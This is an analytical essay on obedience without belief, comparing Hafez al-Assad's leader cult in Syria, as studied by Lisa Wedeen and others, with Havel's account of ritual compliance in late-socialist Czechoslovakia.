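# Obedience without belief in regimes whose citizens act "as if"

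## Rituals that few believed, in Assad's Syria and late socialism

Hafez al-Assad ruled Syria from 1970 until his death in 2000. For much of that time, newspapers, television and public ceremonies praised him in terms so extravagant that few people seem to have taken them literally. They called him the nation's "father", its "gallant knight" and its "premier pharmacist". *Ambiguities after Asad* (2000), by the political scientist Lisa Wedeen, describes crowds holding up placards that together formed his face, citizens signing oaths in blood, and shopkeepers putting his picture in their windows. According to Critical Muslim's *revolutionary culture*, hundreds of people at a time spelled out slogans in his honour in sports stadiums, and school lessons in nationalism mixed his sayings with quotations from the Qur'an.

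Organised public praise of this kind is known as a leader cult. In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999, reissued in 2015), Wedeen argues that most Syrians did not believe the official claims of the Syrian cult, and neither did the people employed to write them. She asks why a regime with little money would spend it on such claims, since a government trying to persuade people would presumably choose claims they might believe. She describes citizens as acting "as if": they performed reverence in public without believing in it, usually knowing that their neighbours did not believe in it either.

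The claim about disbelief rests on fieldwork. In her 1998 article *Acting "As If"*, Wedeen describes two and a half years of research in Syria, spread over visits between 1985 and 1996, and open-ended interviews with more than 100 people, including senior officials, dissidents, peasants, sports coaches and poets. This is good evidence that disbelief was common and that people admitted it to those they trusted, but it cannot show what percentage of Syrians disbelieved.

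Other observers had overlooked the cult. The American journalist Milton Viorst, after repeated visits to Damascus, wrote in 1994 that Assad had "shunned the creation of a personality cult", according to Middle East Quarterly's review of *Ambiguities of Domination* (2001). Fred Lawson begins his review of the book by saying that every newcomer to the city is struck by the groups of armed men at key points and the enormous portraits of the president above them. He adds that scholars had written almost exclusively about the men. Much of the later argument is about whether the portraits gave the regime any control beyond what it already had through armed force.

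### Syria from 1970 to 2000

Assad was defence minister when he ousted President Nureddin al-Atassi in a coup in November 1970. He became president the following March in an election with one candidate, as Naharnet's *Syria's Hafez al-Assad* records. He was the first head of state from the Alawites, a religious minority of about a tenth of the population. Posters of him multiplied from the coup onwards, but according to Wedeen, the more exalted language about him stayed within the ruling Baath Party for some years.

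Two crises came before its spread. In February 1982 the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, led an uprising in the city of Hama, and forces loyal to the president's younger brother, Rifaat al-Assad, crushed it in three weeks. Reuters' *Syria's Rifaat al-Assad, the 'butcher of Hama', dies at 88* (2026) puts the death toll at more than 10,000, but also cites a Syrian monitoring group's figure of 30,000 to 40,000 civilians and a Swiss indictment of Rifaat that gave a range of 3,000 to 60,000. Rifaat always denied any part in the killings. Ed Siddons's *The hunt for the 'Butcher of Hama'* (2026) describes an eye doctor who sent his wife and children away and stayed to treat the wounded. Troops tortured him to death in a porcelain factory, and his body came back without its eyes. People still remembered Hama when Syrians hung up the president's portrait in later years.

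The second crisis came from inside the family. Assad had a heart attack in November 1983, and while he was still unwell, posters of his brother Rifaat in uniform appeared in Damascus. For about a week, Rifaat's soldiers replaced pictures of Hafez with pictures of Rifaat, and the security service switched them back. In 1984 Rifaat, by then a vice president, ordered his forces to seize key points in the capital. Hafez talked him out of a fight, Reuters reports, and Rifaat went into exile. Both sides thought it mattered whose face was on the walls, even though they had tanks and can't have hoped to win many converts with photographs.

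Wedeen writes that after Hama and Rifaat's failure, the sacred imagery and the obviously false claims spread beyond the party into the vocabulary of ordinary Syrians. By the mid-1980s the regime depended heavily on such imagery and claims. In the 1990s it still imprisoned and tortured people, though fewer than before, and the rituals continued.

The referendum of December 1991, which gave Assad a fourth seven-year term, shows how such rituals were staged. Charles Glass reports in *Democracy, Syrian Style* (1991) that the country spared no expense despite 80 per cent inflation. Thousands of posters lined the roads, and the motorcades and chanting made it nearly impossible to sleep. The head of Damascus University ordered employees to attend a march at nine on a Saturday morning and warned in the same circular that absentees would be "held responsible". Security men led stragglers out of classrooms.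 The Ministry of Information invited journalists to watch a supposedly spontaneous car rally by the city's Jews before officials had telephoned the Jews themselves. In a joke that went round before the vote, an aide tells Assad that only 0.01 per cent opposed him and asks what more he could want, and Assad replies, "Their names." The official result, according to MDWiki's *1991 Syrian presidential election*, was 6,726,843 votes in favour and 396 against.

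A diplomat suggested to Glass that the president had not organised this campaign, and that Baath Party members were competing to display their affection. Rich merchants had also put up hospitality tents where neighbours could drink coffee and sing his praises. If the diplomat was even partly right, the puzzle changes a little, because private people paid some of the cost for their own reasons and no one person need have weighed the expense against the benefit. But the university circular and the ministry's telephone calls show that state officials directed a good part of the campaign.

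Hafez al-Assad died on 10 June 2000. Portraits of him and two of his sons already covered the streets. Hafez was captioned "The Leader"; Basil, who had died in a car crash in 1994, "The Example"; and Bashar, "The Future". One of Rifaat's own sons declared on television, as Wedeen quotes him, "We have no father other than Hafiz al-Asad." A month after his father's death, Bashar won a single-candidate referendum with 97 per cent of the vote, and he held power until 2024.

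### Late socialism

People performed similar rituals under late socialism, the name scholars use for the period from roughly the 1950s or 1960s to the 1980s in the Soviet Union and the allied states of Eastern Europe. The public rituals continued after the mass terror of Stalin's time ended. Workers and students marched on May Day in columns that their factory or institute had assembled. Shops and offices displayed slogans. Members of the party and its youth league sat through meetings and raised their hands for resolutions that officials had worded in advance, and elections with one candidate per seat regularly produced majorities above 99 per cent. Flattery of the leader was generally milder than in Syria, although Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, received the Lenin Prize for Literature for ghostwritten memoirs. People who declined to take part risked losing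 a promotion or a child's university place more often than they risked prison. The Czech playwright and dissident Václav Havel and the Leningrad-born anthropologist Alexei Yurchak wrote two of the best-known accounts of life under these rules, and they disagree about what the participants were doing.

### Why people usually obey

Explanations of obedience tend to cite legitimacy, material benefit or coercion. Each helps explain the Syrian case, but none explains why official rhetoric called Assad the country's "premier pharmacist".

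A ruler has legitimacy when people obey because they think he has a right to command. Wedeen objects that this idea presupposes belief or emotional commitment, as do the related ideas of charisma and hegemony (the acceptance of a ruling group's outlook as common sense). If few people believed the rhetoric, it can hardly have worked by persuading them. Assad might still have had some legitimacy from another source, such as the stability he brought after years of coups. But that legitimacy would not have depended on the cult, so it would not explain why anyone paid for the cult.

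Material benefit is the exchange of goods for loyalty. Wedeen grants that the regime, as distinct from the cult, earned some genuine loyalty by distributing goods and services, and that its welfare policies had protected students, teachers and salaried professionals. By 2000 it was offering little in return for loyalty. Even after a 25 per cent rise, public salaries were about 100 dollars a month, too little to live on. In any case, material benefit does not explain why the regime spent money on posters, since a government that wanted gratitude could have spent it on wages.

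That leaves coercion, the obvious explanation in a country that had been through Hama. Wedeen does not dismiss it, but in a passage that Lawson quotes she argues that explanations based on outright coercion "remain incomplete" because they neglect the part that language and symbols play in power. She points out that arrests and torture declined in the 1990s while people went on obeying. This evidence is weaker than it looks. A threat that everyone takes seriously seldom has to be carried out, so we would also expect arrests to fall if people obeyed only out of fear. The regime also used coercion and symbols together. In December 1995, it released about 1,200 political prisoners on condition that they sign an oath of loyalty.

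Coercion explains why people obey better than it explains what they are ordered to say. Frightened people will pay their taxes and keep quiet about politics, which is most of what a dictator needs from them. It is not clear why he would also want them to repeat claims that few people believe, such as that he is good at pharmacy.

### Belief, support and compliance

Discussions of these regimes often conflate belief, support and compliance, though each can exist without the others. Belief is accepting official claims as true. Support is preferring the ruler to the realistic alternatives. Compliance is doing what the regime requires, such as marching, chanting or voting yes.

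Compliance, support and belief were plainly separate in people Glass met. Most of Syria's Jews, many Christians and the Alawites feared for their property, and possibly for their lives, if the Muslim Brotherhood took over. Many businessmen preferred Assad to the instability before him, when there had been a coup every couple of years. People could support Assad for these reasons without believing the rhetoric. An old friend whom Glass found waiting in the car rally said "Why say no?" and that he had to follow the rules, which explains why he complied but not whether he supported Assad or believed the rhetoric. In another Jewish home, Glass's host said that the community had been poor before Assad and now had everything it needed. He also said that men from three Jewish families had gone to prison for trying to leave the country illegally.

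So a Damascus merchant could laugh at the pharmacist claim in the evening, hang the portrait in his window the next morning, and still vote for Assad in a free election if the alternative was the Brotherhood. The merchant next door could do the same but vote for the Brotherhood, and a passerby couldn't tell the two apart.

The 99.99 per cent result of 1991 measures only compliance, and only if the votes were counted. Jokes are evidence of disbelief. Middle East Quarterly's reviewer goes further and describes the jokes and cartoons that Wedeen collected as ways for Syrians to express "their hatred of the rulers". Some surely were, but people can find their president's titles ridiculous without hating him, just as they can mock a monarchy they would vote to keep.

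### Preference falsification and common knowledge

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for stating in public a preference that differs from the one held in private. For example, a dinner guest who dislikes the fish might notice the host watching and ask for the recipe. She does more than keep quiet. She displays a false preference, which gives any other guest who dislikes the fish a little more reason to think he is the only one. In the middle of a demonstration, a Syrian friend made a similar point to Glass about the whole country. Even within a family, he said, some people dislike each other, so wasn't it strange that no one in the country disliked the president?

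The friend had obviously not been fooled, and probably few of the marchers around him had been either, but that did not make their disbelief common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If a manager writes separately to each of ten employees to say that the office will close, all ten know, but none can be sure that the others do. If she announces it in a meeting, each employee sees the other nine hear it, and sees that they see him hear it. In symbols, with E(p) for "everyone knows that p", the separate letters guarantee only E(p), whereas the meeting gives E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))) and so on. These further levels matter when an action is worth taking only with others. An employee who would join a protest with nine others but never protest alone needs to know both what the others know and what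 they expect him to do.

Shared laughter works like the meeting. When someone tells a joke and the room laughs, Wedeen writes, people cancel the isolation that the cult creates and affirm "their shared status as unwilling conscripts". But the knowledge is common only to the people in that room, and a country could contain a hundred thousand such rooms without anyone being sure how many there were. The people in the room also learn only that nobody present believes, not whether anybody would act on that disbelief.

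Wedeen argues that performing obedience disciplines people, whatever they think. Havel, Yurchak and the philosopher Slavoj Žižek focus on the ritual itself and how a system can run on participation without conviction. Other scholars read absurd propaganda as a signal of strength that a weak government could not send, and still others hold that people obey because they cannot count on anyone else to stop. The choice between these views depends largely on three questions: whether citizens really disbelieve, whether displays of power deter dissent, and whether rule of this kind lasts.

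## Wedeen's view that performing obedience disciplines people

Wedeen argues that the rituals of the Assad cult disciplined civilians by making them perform obedience and watch others perform it. She calls this form of control disciplinary-symbolic power, as distinct from punishment. "Discipline" here has roughly the sense that the French philosopher Michel Foucault gave it, the training of conduct through routine and observation. Military drill works in much the same way. Recruits turn left on command, whatever they believe, and after a few weeks they do it without thinking, having watched a few hundred others do it too. Wedeen ends her 2000 essay with the ways in which liberal markets also discipline people, for instance when employers fire inefficient workers, or offer incentives that make rivals of people who might otherwise have organised together.

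A regime that rules this way does not need people to believe in it, because it only has to govern what they do in public. In 2000, when Bashar al-Assad's interest in the internet was raising hopes of change, Wedeen therefore predicted that new technology would not necessarily weaken the politics of "as if", since public pretence works "not on what people think or know, but on how they act". A civil servant who read foreign newspapers online would be better informed about the president but could still say the expected things about him at work.

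### The soldier M and his dream

*Acting "As If"* opens with a story about a soldier whom Wedeen calls M, which she heard in Syria from a close friend of his. A high-ranking officer visited M's regiment and ordered the soldiers to recount their dreams from the night before. One soldier said that he had seen the leader's image in the sky, and that the men had climbed ladders of fire to kiss it. The next had seen the leader crush the sun in his hand until the earth went dark, and then light up the sky with his own face. Others described similar dreams. When M's turn came, he stepped forward, saluted and said, "I saw that my mother is a prostitute in your bedroom." He was beaten and discharged. He later explained that he had "meant that his country is a whore".

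Wedeen did not witness the event. She heard about it from a friend she counts among her most reliable sources, but she writes that it "allegedly" took place, and a story this neat may have been embellished. It still illustrates how an order of this kind affects the people who receive it, and the friend evidently thought it was about more than one soldier's temper.

The officer had no way of checking what the soldiers said they had dreamt, and he can't have believed that a whole regiment had dreamt of the president on the same night. He therefore learned nothing about who was loyal, but he could find out whether each man would invent a dream on demand and whether he knew the expected style. Once M had spoken, the regiment was also waiting to see what the officer would do. If he had laughed or let it pass, the soldiers would have learned that they could get away with such an answer.

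The first soldier had no script, so he had to work out from the order what kind of dream the officer wanted, drawing on years of newspapers and school lessons. When nobody corrected him, he and everyone behind him in the line knew he had guessed right. The second soldier outdid him. By the time the order reached the tenth man, "I don't remember, sir" would have sounded like a refusal, though on most mornings it would be a truthful and harmless answer.

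The soldiers also learned, almost for certain, that their comrades were lying. They all heard the dreams together, so their disbelief was close to common knowledge. This need not have weakened the officer's hold on them, because they had also watched one disbeliever after another obey him. A soldier who is thinking of refusing an order needs to know whether others will refuse it, rather than whether they believe in it.

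M kept to the form of the exercise, including the salute, and changed only what he said. This made the other soldiers' dreams look worse, because they could no longer tell themselves that there had been nothing else to say. Then they saw how he was punished. A beating and a discharge were mild by the standards of a state that had flattened whole sections of Hama, but making up a dream brought no punishment at all. Anyone who heard the story later could enjoy M's nerve, but would also have gathered that the rest of the regiment went along.

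### How the rituals worked on people

The soldiers in the line were largely following a guideline. Wedeen writes that the cult specified "both the form and content of 'civic' obedience". A schoolteacher whose pupil asks about the president can answer safely with a stock official phrase instead of improvising, whereas she would learn only what to avoid from a law against insulting him. Wedeen describes the pictures of Hafez, Basil and Bashar that covered the streets in the 1990s as both signals of the family's succession plans and guidelines for acceptable speech and conduct. Anyone who had read the caption "The Future" under Bashar's face knew how to talk about him well before he became president.

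The rituals also gave officials occasions to enforce obedience. Loyalty is hard to observe because loyal and disloyal people behave the same way on most days. A compulsory march forces the disloyal to either obey or visibly refuse. It also gives the enforcers practice. When Damascus University ordered its staff to march in 1991, the people who wrote the circular and cleared the classrooms were showing their own superiors that they were reliable.

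Wedeen argues that images of the placard crowds and the shop-window portraits gave Syrians across the country, including those who took no part in the ceremonies, an impression of Assad's power "independent of his readiness to use it". A viewer at home could see that many people who looked like his neighbours were marching, but not why. Making this impression takes few government resources because the citizens provide most of the labour, whereas arresting the same number of people would require police, cells and paperwork.

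Wedeen's account also allows for an effect like that of advertising. Few people believe that a soft drink will bring them friends, but companies keep paying to show the bottle at parties because customers who often see the two together tend to associate them. Similarly, a Syrian could reject the claim that Assad was the nation's father and still have trouble picturing anyone else as president after hearing it for twenty years. By June 2000 the three captioned portraits had been up for about six years, and Bashar was the expected successor. It is hard to say how much the captions contributed to that, since he was also the president's son and nobody was allowed to put up pictures of a rival. Of all the mechanisms, this one is the closest to ordinary persuasion. If it mattered much, the cult did change what people thought, if only slightly, and Wedeen's contrast between shaping belief and shaping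 conduct is less sharp than she makes it.

Complicity is easiest to see in stadium displays. A student who holds up one of the thousands of placards that form the president's portrait helps produce the display that will impress everyone else. If he stays at home, he leaves a gap in the portrait, and his supervisor knows whose seat is empty. So he goes, and is then badly placed to criticise the others who went. The political scientist Salwa Ismail describes a much darker version in *The Rule of Violence* (2018). The regime held mass rallies in support of its assaults on Aleppo in 1980 and Hama in 1982, and combined them with events such as opening a dam or distributing seed, so a farmer who came for the seed would have found himself in a crowd cheering an attack on a Syrian city.

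Wedeen also argues that the cult drained citizens' political energies by filling public space with "monotonous slogans and empty gestures". This makes two claims, that the cult tired people out and that it crowded public space. Lawson, reviewing Wedeen's book, emphasises the second, writing that official symbols left Syrians no room in public to articulate alternatives. An interview from many years later gives the second claim some support. In *Narratives of Fear in Syria* (2016), the political scientist Wendy Pearlman quotes a man in his twenties from Daraa, in the south, who watched his town's first protest march come towards him in 2011. He found it "a weird feeling", because until then the only demonstrations had been in favour of the regime.

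Wedeen also says that seeing others obey may make each person feel isolated in his disbelief. This is harder to explain, because people who act "as if" usually know that their neighbours are pretending too. Most likely, they know that people in general are pretending but not whether a particular colleague is. A dentist from a rural area told Pearlman that "nobody trusted anyone else", and that anyone who said something out of the ordinary would be suspected of being an informer testing people's reactions. In his account, the fear of informers divides people, and that fear would have existed without the cult. The cult may have made it worse by defining so precisely what counted as ordinary.

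### Why absurd praise was useful

Wedeen argues that the Syrian regime gained by asking for praise that hardly anyone could mean. The more absurd the performance, she writes, the more clearly it showed that the regime "could make most people obey most of the time".

Suppose that 95 of the 100 employees in a ministry sign a statement saying that the president has brought stability, and that 60 of them would have signed without pressure because they think it is true. An observer can attribute only 35 of the signatures to the regime's power. If 95 sign a statement calling him the country's premier pharmacist, which only one would have signed freely, the observer can attribute 94 to it. The visible effect of compulsion is the share of people who perform minus the share who would have performed voluntarily, so the easiest way for a regime to increase it is to choose a claim that almost nobody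 would endorse freely. Sincere praise is evidence of loyalty, which is worth having but may not last, whereas praise that everyone knows to be insincere is evidence that the regime gets its way whether or not people are loyal.

This works only if s stays high. If 40 of the 100 had refused to sign the pharmacist statement, the ministry would have learned that refusal was common and survivable, and the regime would have done better to ask for nothing. Absurd demands are therefore risky, and they suit a government already confident of being obeyed. Haifeng Huang's later theory of propaganda as a signal of strength starts from a similar idea. People also have to recognise the claim as false and know it well enough to repeat it. This fits Wedeen's dates. She thinks the cult increasingly came to work as a form of discipline once its rhetoric was "both flagrantly fictitious and thoroughly familiar",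 some years after the first posters went up.

None of this shows that Assad or his advisers planned it. The officer in M's story only ordered the soldiers to describe their dreams. The soldiers came up with the ladders of fire themselves, and the second tried to outdo the first. If the party members and merchants of the 1991 campaign were competing in the same way, the language could have become more and more extravagant without anyone deciding that it should. Wedeen's argument therefore explains what absurd praise did for the regime better than it explains where the praise came from, and it doesn't fully answer her question of why a poor state spent money on it.

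### Jokes and tolerated satire

Syrians also made fun of all this, sometimes with official permission. So many critical cartoons, films and television comedies reached the public that Wedeen wonders why a regime claiming to be omnipotent tolerated them.

In Wedeen's view, both permitted and prohibited mockery were partly effective as resistance because they ended the isolation of people who disbelieved. A popular comedy sketch can do this for far more people than a joke in a living room, because each viewer knows that much of the country is watching and probably laughing at the same line.

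But people who laugh together also confirm that they are all going to march again on Saturday. Each learns that nobody believes and that everybody obeys anyway, so he has little reason to expect others to join him if he refuses. This is why Wedeen claims that the cult was powerful "in part, because it was unbelievable". She cites Žižek's point that people who keep an ironic distance from what they are doing are still doing it.

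The two effects can go closely together, as in the joke about the 1991 referendum in which Assad asks for the names of the 0.01 per cent who voted against him. Whoever tells it is mocking the official result. But it is only funny to people who assume the president would want to hunt down his last few hundred opponents, so everyone who laughs is also acknowledging that he might.

This argument risks fitting any outcome, because satire counts as resistance if it weakened the regime and as support if the regime survived it. To get further, we would need to know when one effect outweighs the other, which Wedeen's essay doesn't explain. The censors banned some mockery and allowed some. This is weak evidence that mockery both helped and harmed the regime, since they would have had no reason to ban any if it only helped, or to allow any if it only harmed. But we would expect the same pattern if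 they simply let comedians make fun of minor officials but not the president. In that case, the tolerated satire is weaker evidence about the cult than Wedeen thinks.

### The objection that fear explains everything

A sceptic could accept nearly every detail so far and still deny that the cult mattered. On this view, Syrians performed because they were afraid of what would happen if they didn't. M's story ends in a beating, and the university warned absentees in its circular that they would be held accountable. The security services would have kept order without the chanting, which would have stopped within days if they had been removed. The rituals would then be a result of the regime's power and not one of its causes.

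The sceptic is surely right that the rituals depended on force, and Wedeen doesn't deny it. She wrote in her 2000 essay that the cult produced obedience partly by spreading "credible threats of punishment". They disagree about whether the security services alone would have produced as much obedience. In December 2021 the American Political Science Association published a symposium for the twentieth anniversary of Wedeen's book. In *Implications of Wedeen's Ambiguities of Domination for the Analysis of Political Violence*, Wood (2021) considered what the book means for research on violence. Another contributor, the political scientist Adria Lawrence, replied to the objection about fear that displaying obedience is different from threatening punishment.

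Threats of force and displays of obedience both discourage dissent, but they give citizens different information. A photograph of a tank outside a ministry gives them some idea of what the government might do to them, while a photograph of ten thousand civil servants cheering there gives them some idea of what other citizens are doing. Even a person who cares only about his own safety needs both kinds of information, because his risk of arrest depends on how many others join him in defying the government. Suppose the police can arrest 10,000 people in a month. If 5,000 people defy them, each can expect to be arrested, but if a million do, each has about a 1 in 100 chance. He judges how many others would join him by watching how they behave. If that is right, the cult and the security services are compatible explanations for why people obeyed, because the display of obedience made a limited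 number of police more frightening.

Some evidence that seems to favour the sceptic fits Lawrence's distinction rather well. Pearlman interviewed 200 Syrian refugees in Jordan and Turkey in 2012 and 2013, and fear was the theme that struck her most. She calls the kind they remembered from before 2011 "silencing fear", meaning fear that leads people to submit. A lawyer told her that one security officer with a notebook could control a town of 20,000, because having your name written down was the end of you. He was describing only fear of punishment. But another man kept silent because he expected to lose other people's company. He would stop himself from speaking because he saw that everyone around him was "intimidated and silent", and if he spoke he would "stick out, and nobody would want anything to do with you".

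The people he was watching, though, were keeping quiet, not chanting. If silence was enough to stop him, a regime could have relied on silence and saved the cost of the posters. For the cult to have mattered, public praise must have added something, and it probably did. A silent man may be frightened, indifferent or just tired, so nobody can tell much from his silence about whether he would join a protest. People who turn out to chant on a Saturday have visibly gone to some trouble, and anyone who isn't chanting stands out. No one at the time measured how much public praise added to the effect of silence in Syria.

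Lawrence also doubts two parts of Wedeen's account, complicity and fatigue, and both are weak points. People seldom feel guilty for things that everyone knows they were forced to do. M's comrades may have felt ashamed, relieved, or furious with the officer, and only the shame would help the regime. Pearlman's interviews do show younger Syrians holding their elders responsible. A man in his thirties from Hama said that he now asks his father, "Why were you silent all of those years?" and that people his age say this to that whole generation. But he was again blaming them for silence, not for praising the regime. He had also come to see their compliance as something to break with, so even if complicity kept the parents quiet, it seems to have left their children with a grievance.

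Wedeen's claim that performing obedience tires people is less convincing than her claim about crowded public space, which doesn't depend on people's mood. Repeating a slogan takes little energy once you've stopped listening to it, and being marched around on a day off can make people angry as easily as tired. If the government wanted its citizens exhausted, low pay was a simpler method, and it was already paying public employees less than they could live on.

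Habit might be better evidence for discipline than either. A man who had left Syria as a child told Pearlman about meeting people who had just got out. At first they all repeated that everything was fine, Syria was a great country and the economy was doing well. He reckoned that they took six months to a year to say what they thought, and even then they whispered. Since they were already abroad, this looks like the trained conduct that Wedeen describes, continuing after the required performances had ended. But his own explanation, that "even outside Syria you feel that someone is listening", sounds like fear again. The newcomers probably could not have told him whether they were acting from habit or fear.

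### Hama and the 1990s

Wedeen's main historical evidence that the cult had an effect of its own is the decline in arrests and torture in the 1990s, when, she writes, the cult had "effectively displaced, although not replaced" overt coercion. But fear alone could also have kept arrests low, so the decline would be stronger evidence if Syrians had become less afraid over the same years.

Ismail gives strong reasons to think that Syrians still had plenty to fear. She argues that the detention camp and the massacre were the two main instruments of government under both Assads, and that they not only removed opponents but also showed people who had never been arrested what kind of state they lived in. Many Syrians outside Hama never knew how many had died there in 1982, but they knew that something unspeakable had happened and lived in fear that the regime would "do Hama again". In November 2000,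 security forces shot and killed protesters in the southern town of al-Suwayda, and people called it "the Hama experience". A former resident told Ismail about threats, discussed in the municipal offices, that al-Suwayda was no dearer to the regime than Hama had been.

Syrians in the 1990s still faced coercion, in addition to remembering it from earlier years. Ismail describes security-service kiosks on street corners, military checkpoints, and routine assaults by security men on people going about their daily business. She also cites the testimony of Reda Haddad, whom the regime imprisoned from 1980 to 1995. Arrests can fall for years while people arrested earlier remain in prison, and the relatives of someone held throughout that time would have noticed little decline in coercion.

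Ismail and Wedeen both think that people become obedient subjects through what the regime does to them and makes them do, and that this goes deeper than a calculation of risks. They disagree about which experience mattered most, with Ismail emphasizing massacres and Wedeen emphasizing the cult and its posters. The disagreement is harder to settle because the cult spread into ordinary life just after Hama, so the two candidate causes of the obedience of the 1990s arrived almost together.

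The interviews don't separate the two either, because they are probably biased in opposite directions. Pearlman notes that Wedeen herself saw how difficult it was to find out how afraid Syrians were in Hafez al-Assad's time, because admitting that you obeyed out of fear would have contradicted the cult's claim that you obeyed out of love. So Wedeen's interviewees may have understated their fear. Pearlman's were free to talk, but most of them were Sunni Muslims who supported the uprising, and they were looking back from exile. They may have overstated their fear, because "I was afraid" is a more comfortable explanation of having once chanted for the president than "I was used to it".

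Age is a better way to tell the explanations apart. If the memory of Hama kept people obedient, it should have had less hold on those too young to remember it. Pearlman found some sign of this. The man who asks his father about the years of silence said that his parents had seen corpses on the way to a hospital in 1982, and that his father couldn't bear to watch anything political on television afterwards. His own generation was afraid, he said, "but not like them". Another man of about his age, also from Hama, called himself and his contemporaries "the copy of the copy", because they had learned their fear from their families rather than from experience. Many hadn't been told the facts. Young activists told Ismail that they didn't hear how relatives had died in 1982 until the 2011 uprising, when their families were trying to persuade them to stop.

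These younger Syrians had also grown up with the cult. A man in his twenties from Homs told Pearlman that at age six he found Hafez al-Assad's picture on his notebook and again on the classroom wall, and then went outside to chant that he would protect the president with his blood and soul. "He programmed us," he said. For a child like him, the portraits at school and the alarm on his father's face were parts of one lesson. The chanting can't have been enough to replace fear, or the regime would not have needed the checkpoints. But a child who had never heard what happened in Hama would still have learned at school exactly what to do to stay out of trouble, and seen every other child doing it.

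Iraq doesn't fit easily with the idea that a cult displaces violence. According to Pearlman, Wedeen judged Assad's rule to be less frightening than Saddam Hussein's. Yet Saddam covered Iraq with his own portraits, so the more violent regime also had plenty of ritual. Two countries can't prove much, but in both the dictator seems to have used ritual and violence together rather than substituting one for the other.

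Events after Hafez al-Assad's death suggest the same thing. Wedeen took the peaceful handover to Bashar as a sign that the official rhetoric was effective, although an intact army and security service would explain it equally well. Bashar reportedly ordered his picture removed from all non-governmental buildings, and activists began holding forums and circulating petitions for reform, in what Syrians called the Damascus Spring. Pearlman reports that some of them found their fellow citizens' dread of taking any part in politics to be a major obstacle. Within months the government closed the forums and arrested people.

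## Havel, Žižek and Yurchak on ritual in late socialism

Fear is hard to rule out as the whole explanation in Syria, because Syrians remembered Hama. It is easier to rule out in Czechoslovakia in the 1970s. Soviet-led troops had invaded in 1968 to end the reforms of the party leader Alexander Dubček, and the police still jailed dissidents, but the usual penalties were mild by Syrian standards. Shopkeepers still put slogans in their windows. Havel tried to explain why in *The Power of the Powerless* (1978). He had been one of the first spokesmen of Charter 77, a dissident group that called on the government to keep its promises on human rights.

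### The greengrocer's sign

Havel imagines the manager of a fruit and vegetable shop who displays the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" among the onions and carrots. The sign came from company headquarters with the vegetables. The manager hasn't thought about how the world's workers might unite. He puts the sign up because he always has, everyone does, and there could be trouble if he didn't.

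Havel argues that by displaying the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!", the greengrocer tells his superiors and any passing informer that he is obedient and therefore has "the right to be left in peace". He has no wish to address the workers of the world. A sign reading "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient" would be more accurate, but he would be ashamed to put it up. The official slogan lets him ask, "What's wrong with the workers of the world uniting?" and avoid admitting, even to himself, that he is protecting his job. Havel thinks the main use of ideology in such a system is to give everyone a respectable excuse, including the senior official who wants to stay in power and talks about serving the working class.

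Havel and Wedeen hold nearly opposite views of what makes a slogan useful. Wedeen thinks the pharmacist claim was useful because hardly anyone could mean it, whereas Havel's greengrocer needs a slogan that somebody could mean. They may both be right, since absurd praise shows observers how much a regime can make people do, while a respectable slogan makes it easier to get people to comply. A government that relied on fairly mild penalties would presumably have more use for respectable slogans.

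Havel writes that a woman who stops at the greengrocer's window could say whether he had tomatoes, but probably not what the slogan on his sign was. She may have hung a similar slogan in her office corridor an hour earlier, and the greengrocer won't notice hers when he visits. But both of them notice that there are slogans on lampposts, noticeboards and apartment windows all over town. They learn from this "panorama", as Havel calls it, what everyone else is doing and what they had better do themselves. Each has added to it, and so has made it a little harder for the other to stop. If forty-nine of the fifty shops on a street have the sign, the one without it stands out, and an inspector can deal with it in one conversation. If twenty windows were bare, he would need twenty conversations, and none of the managers would feel especially exposed.

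Havel calls this mutual pressure "auto-totality", meaning that society imposes total control on itself. He goes further than Wedeen on complicity, arguing that no clear line divides the rulers from the ruled because everyone is both a victim and a supporter of the system. He considers a prime minister more deeply involved than a greengrocer, but both unfree. This seems too generous to the prime minister, who can have the greengrocer moved to a warehouse and faces no such risk from him.

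### Why the system needs participation, and what one refusal does

According to Havel, citizens must behave as though they believe the official claims, or at least tolerate them in silence, but they need not believe them. This compliance, which he calls "living within a lie," is enough to keep the system going.

Ritual helps officials deal with one another as well as control the public. A district secretary who covers a town in slogans that nobody reads is showing the regional secretary that the district is in order. Havel compares the shared ritual to traffic signals for the whole hierarchy. Officials who have never met know how to phrase a request, recognise a reliable colleague and justify a decision. A new leader can take over without a civil war because he and his rivals all have to claim power in the same language. Sincere belief would add little and might cause trouble, because a manager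 who believed that the workers owned the factory might ask why they had no say in running it.

Havel then supposes that one day the greengrocer takes down the slogans, stops voting in elections he knows are a farce, and starts saying what he thinks at meetings. His superiors move him from the shop to the warehouse and cut his pay. He loses his chance of a holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may not get into university. Most of the people who punish him have nothing against him. They do it because others expect it and they don't want to come under suspicion themselves, which is also why he used to display the slogans.

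Havel argues that refusing to display a slogan looks minor but is a serious offence, because the pretence only works if everyone keeps it up. While every shop window has a slogan, displaying one seems to be just what shopkeepers do. Once one shopkeeper refuses, the others can see that they have been choosing to comply. Havel adds that the man who refuses has hidden support, because most people still have some wish to live honestly and will understand what he has done.

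Havel's argument is less secure than his picture of the street. If passers-by never read the sign, few will notice that it has gone, so the refusal matters only if news of it spreads. People who hear about it already knew that the slogans were insincere. They learn that someone was willing to stop and that he now works in a warehouse, much as the soldiers in M's regiment learned what happened to him because of his answer. Whether others follow depends on how many were waiting for someone else to go first. Havel calls the consequences "incalculable", which is honest but leaves open whether one refusal brings down the system or only gets the man punished. The severity of the punishment doesn't show which is more likely, because by Havel's own account the people imposing it act out of habit and caution and haven't judged how dangerous the man is. When Havel wrote, the signatories of Charter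 77 had been refusing in public for well over a year, and the government lasted eleven more years.

### Two kinds of lie

In *Two Concepts of a Lie* (2021), the philosopher Ondřej Krása argues that Havel uses "living within a lie" for two different things. One is deliberate pretence, in which people act as though they believed an ideology that hardly anyone believes. The other is seduction by consumer values, in which people are so taken up with comfort and possessions that they stop caring about anything higher. Pretence of Havel's kind was peculiar to the Soviet bloc, but people in the West could also live the consumerist lie, and Havel thought his country was a warning to them.

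Krása traces the consumerist sense of "living within a lie" to two Czech contemporaries of Havel. Ivan Jirous, the leading thinker of the underground music scene, wanted people to refuse all compromise with the establishment, Western or Eastern. The philosopher Jan Patočka, to whose memory Havel dedicated the essay, contrasted a life directed towards truth with one absorbed in everyday needs. Neither described the alternative as living within a lie.

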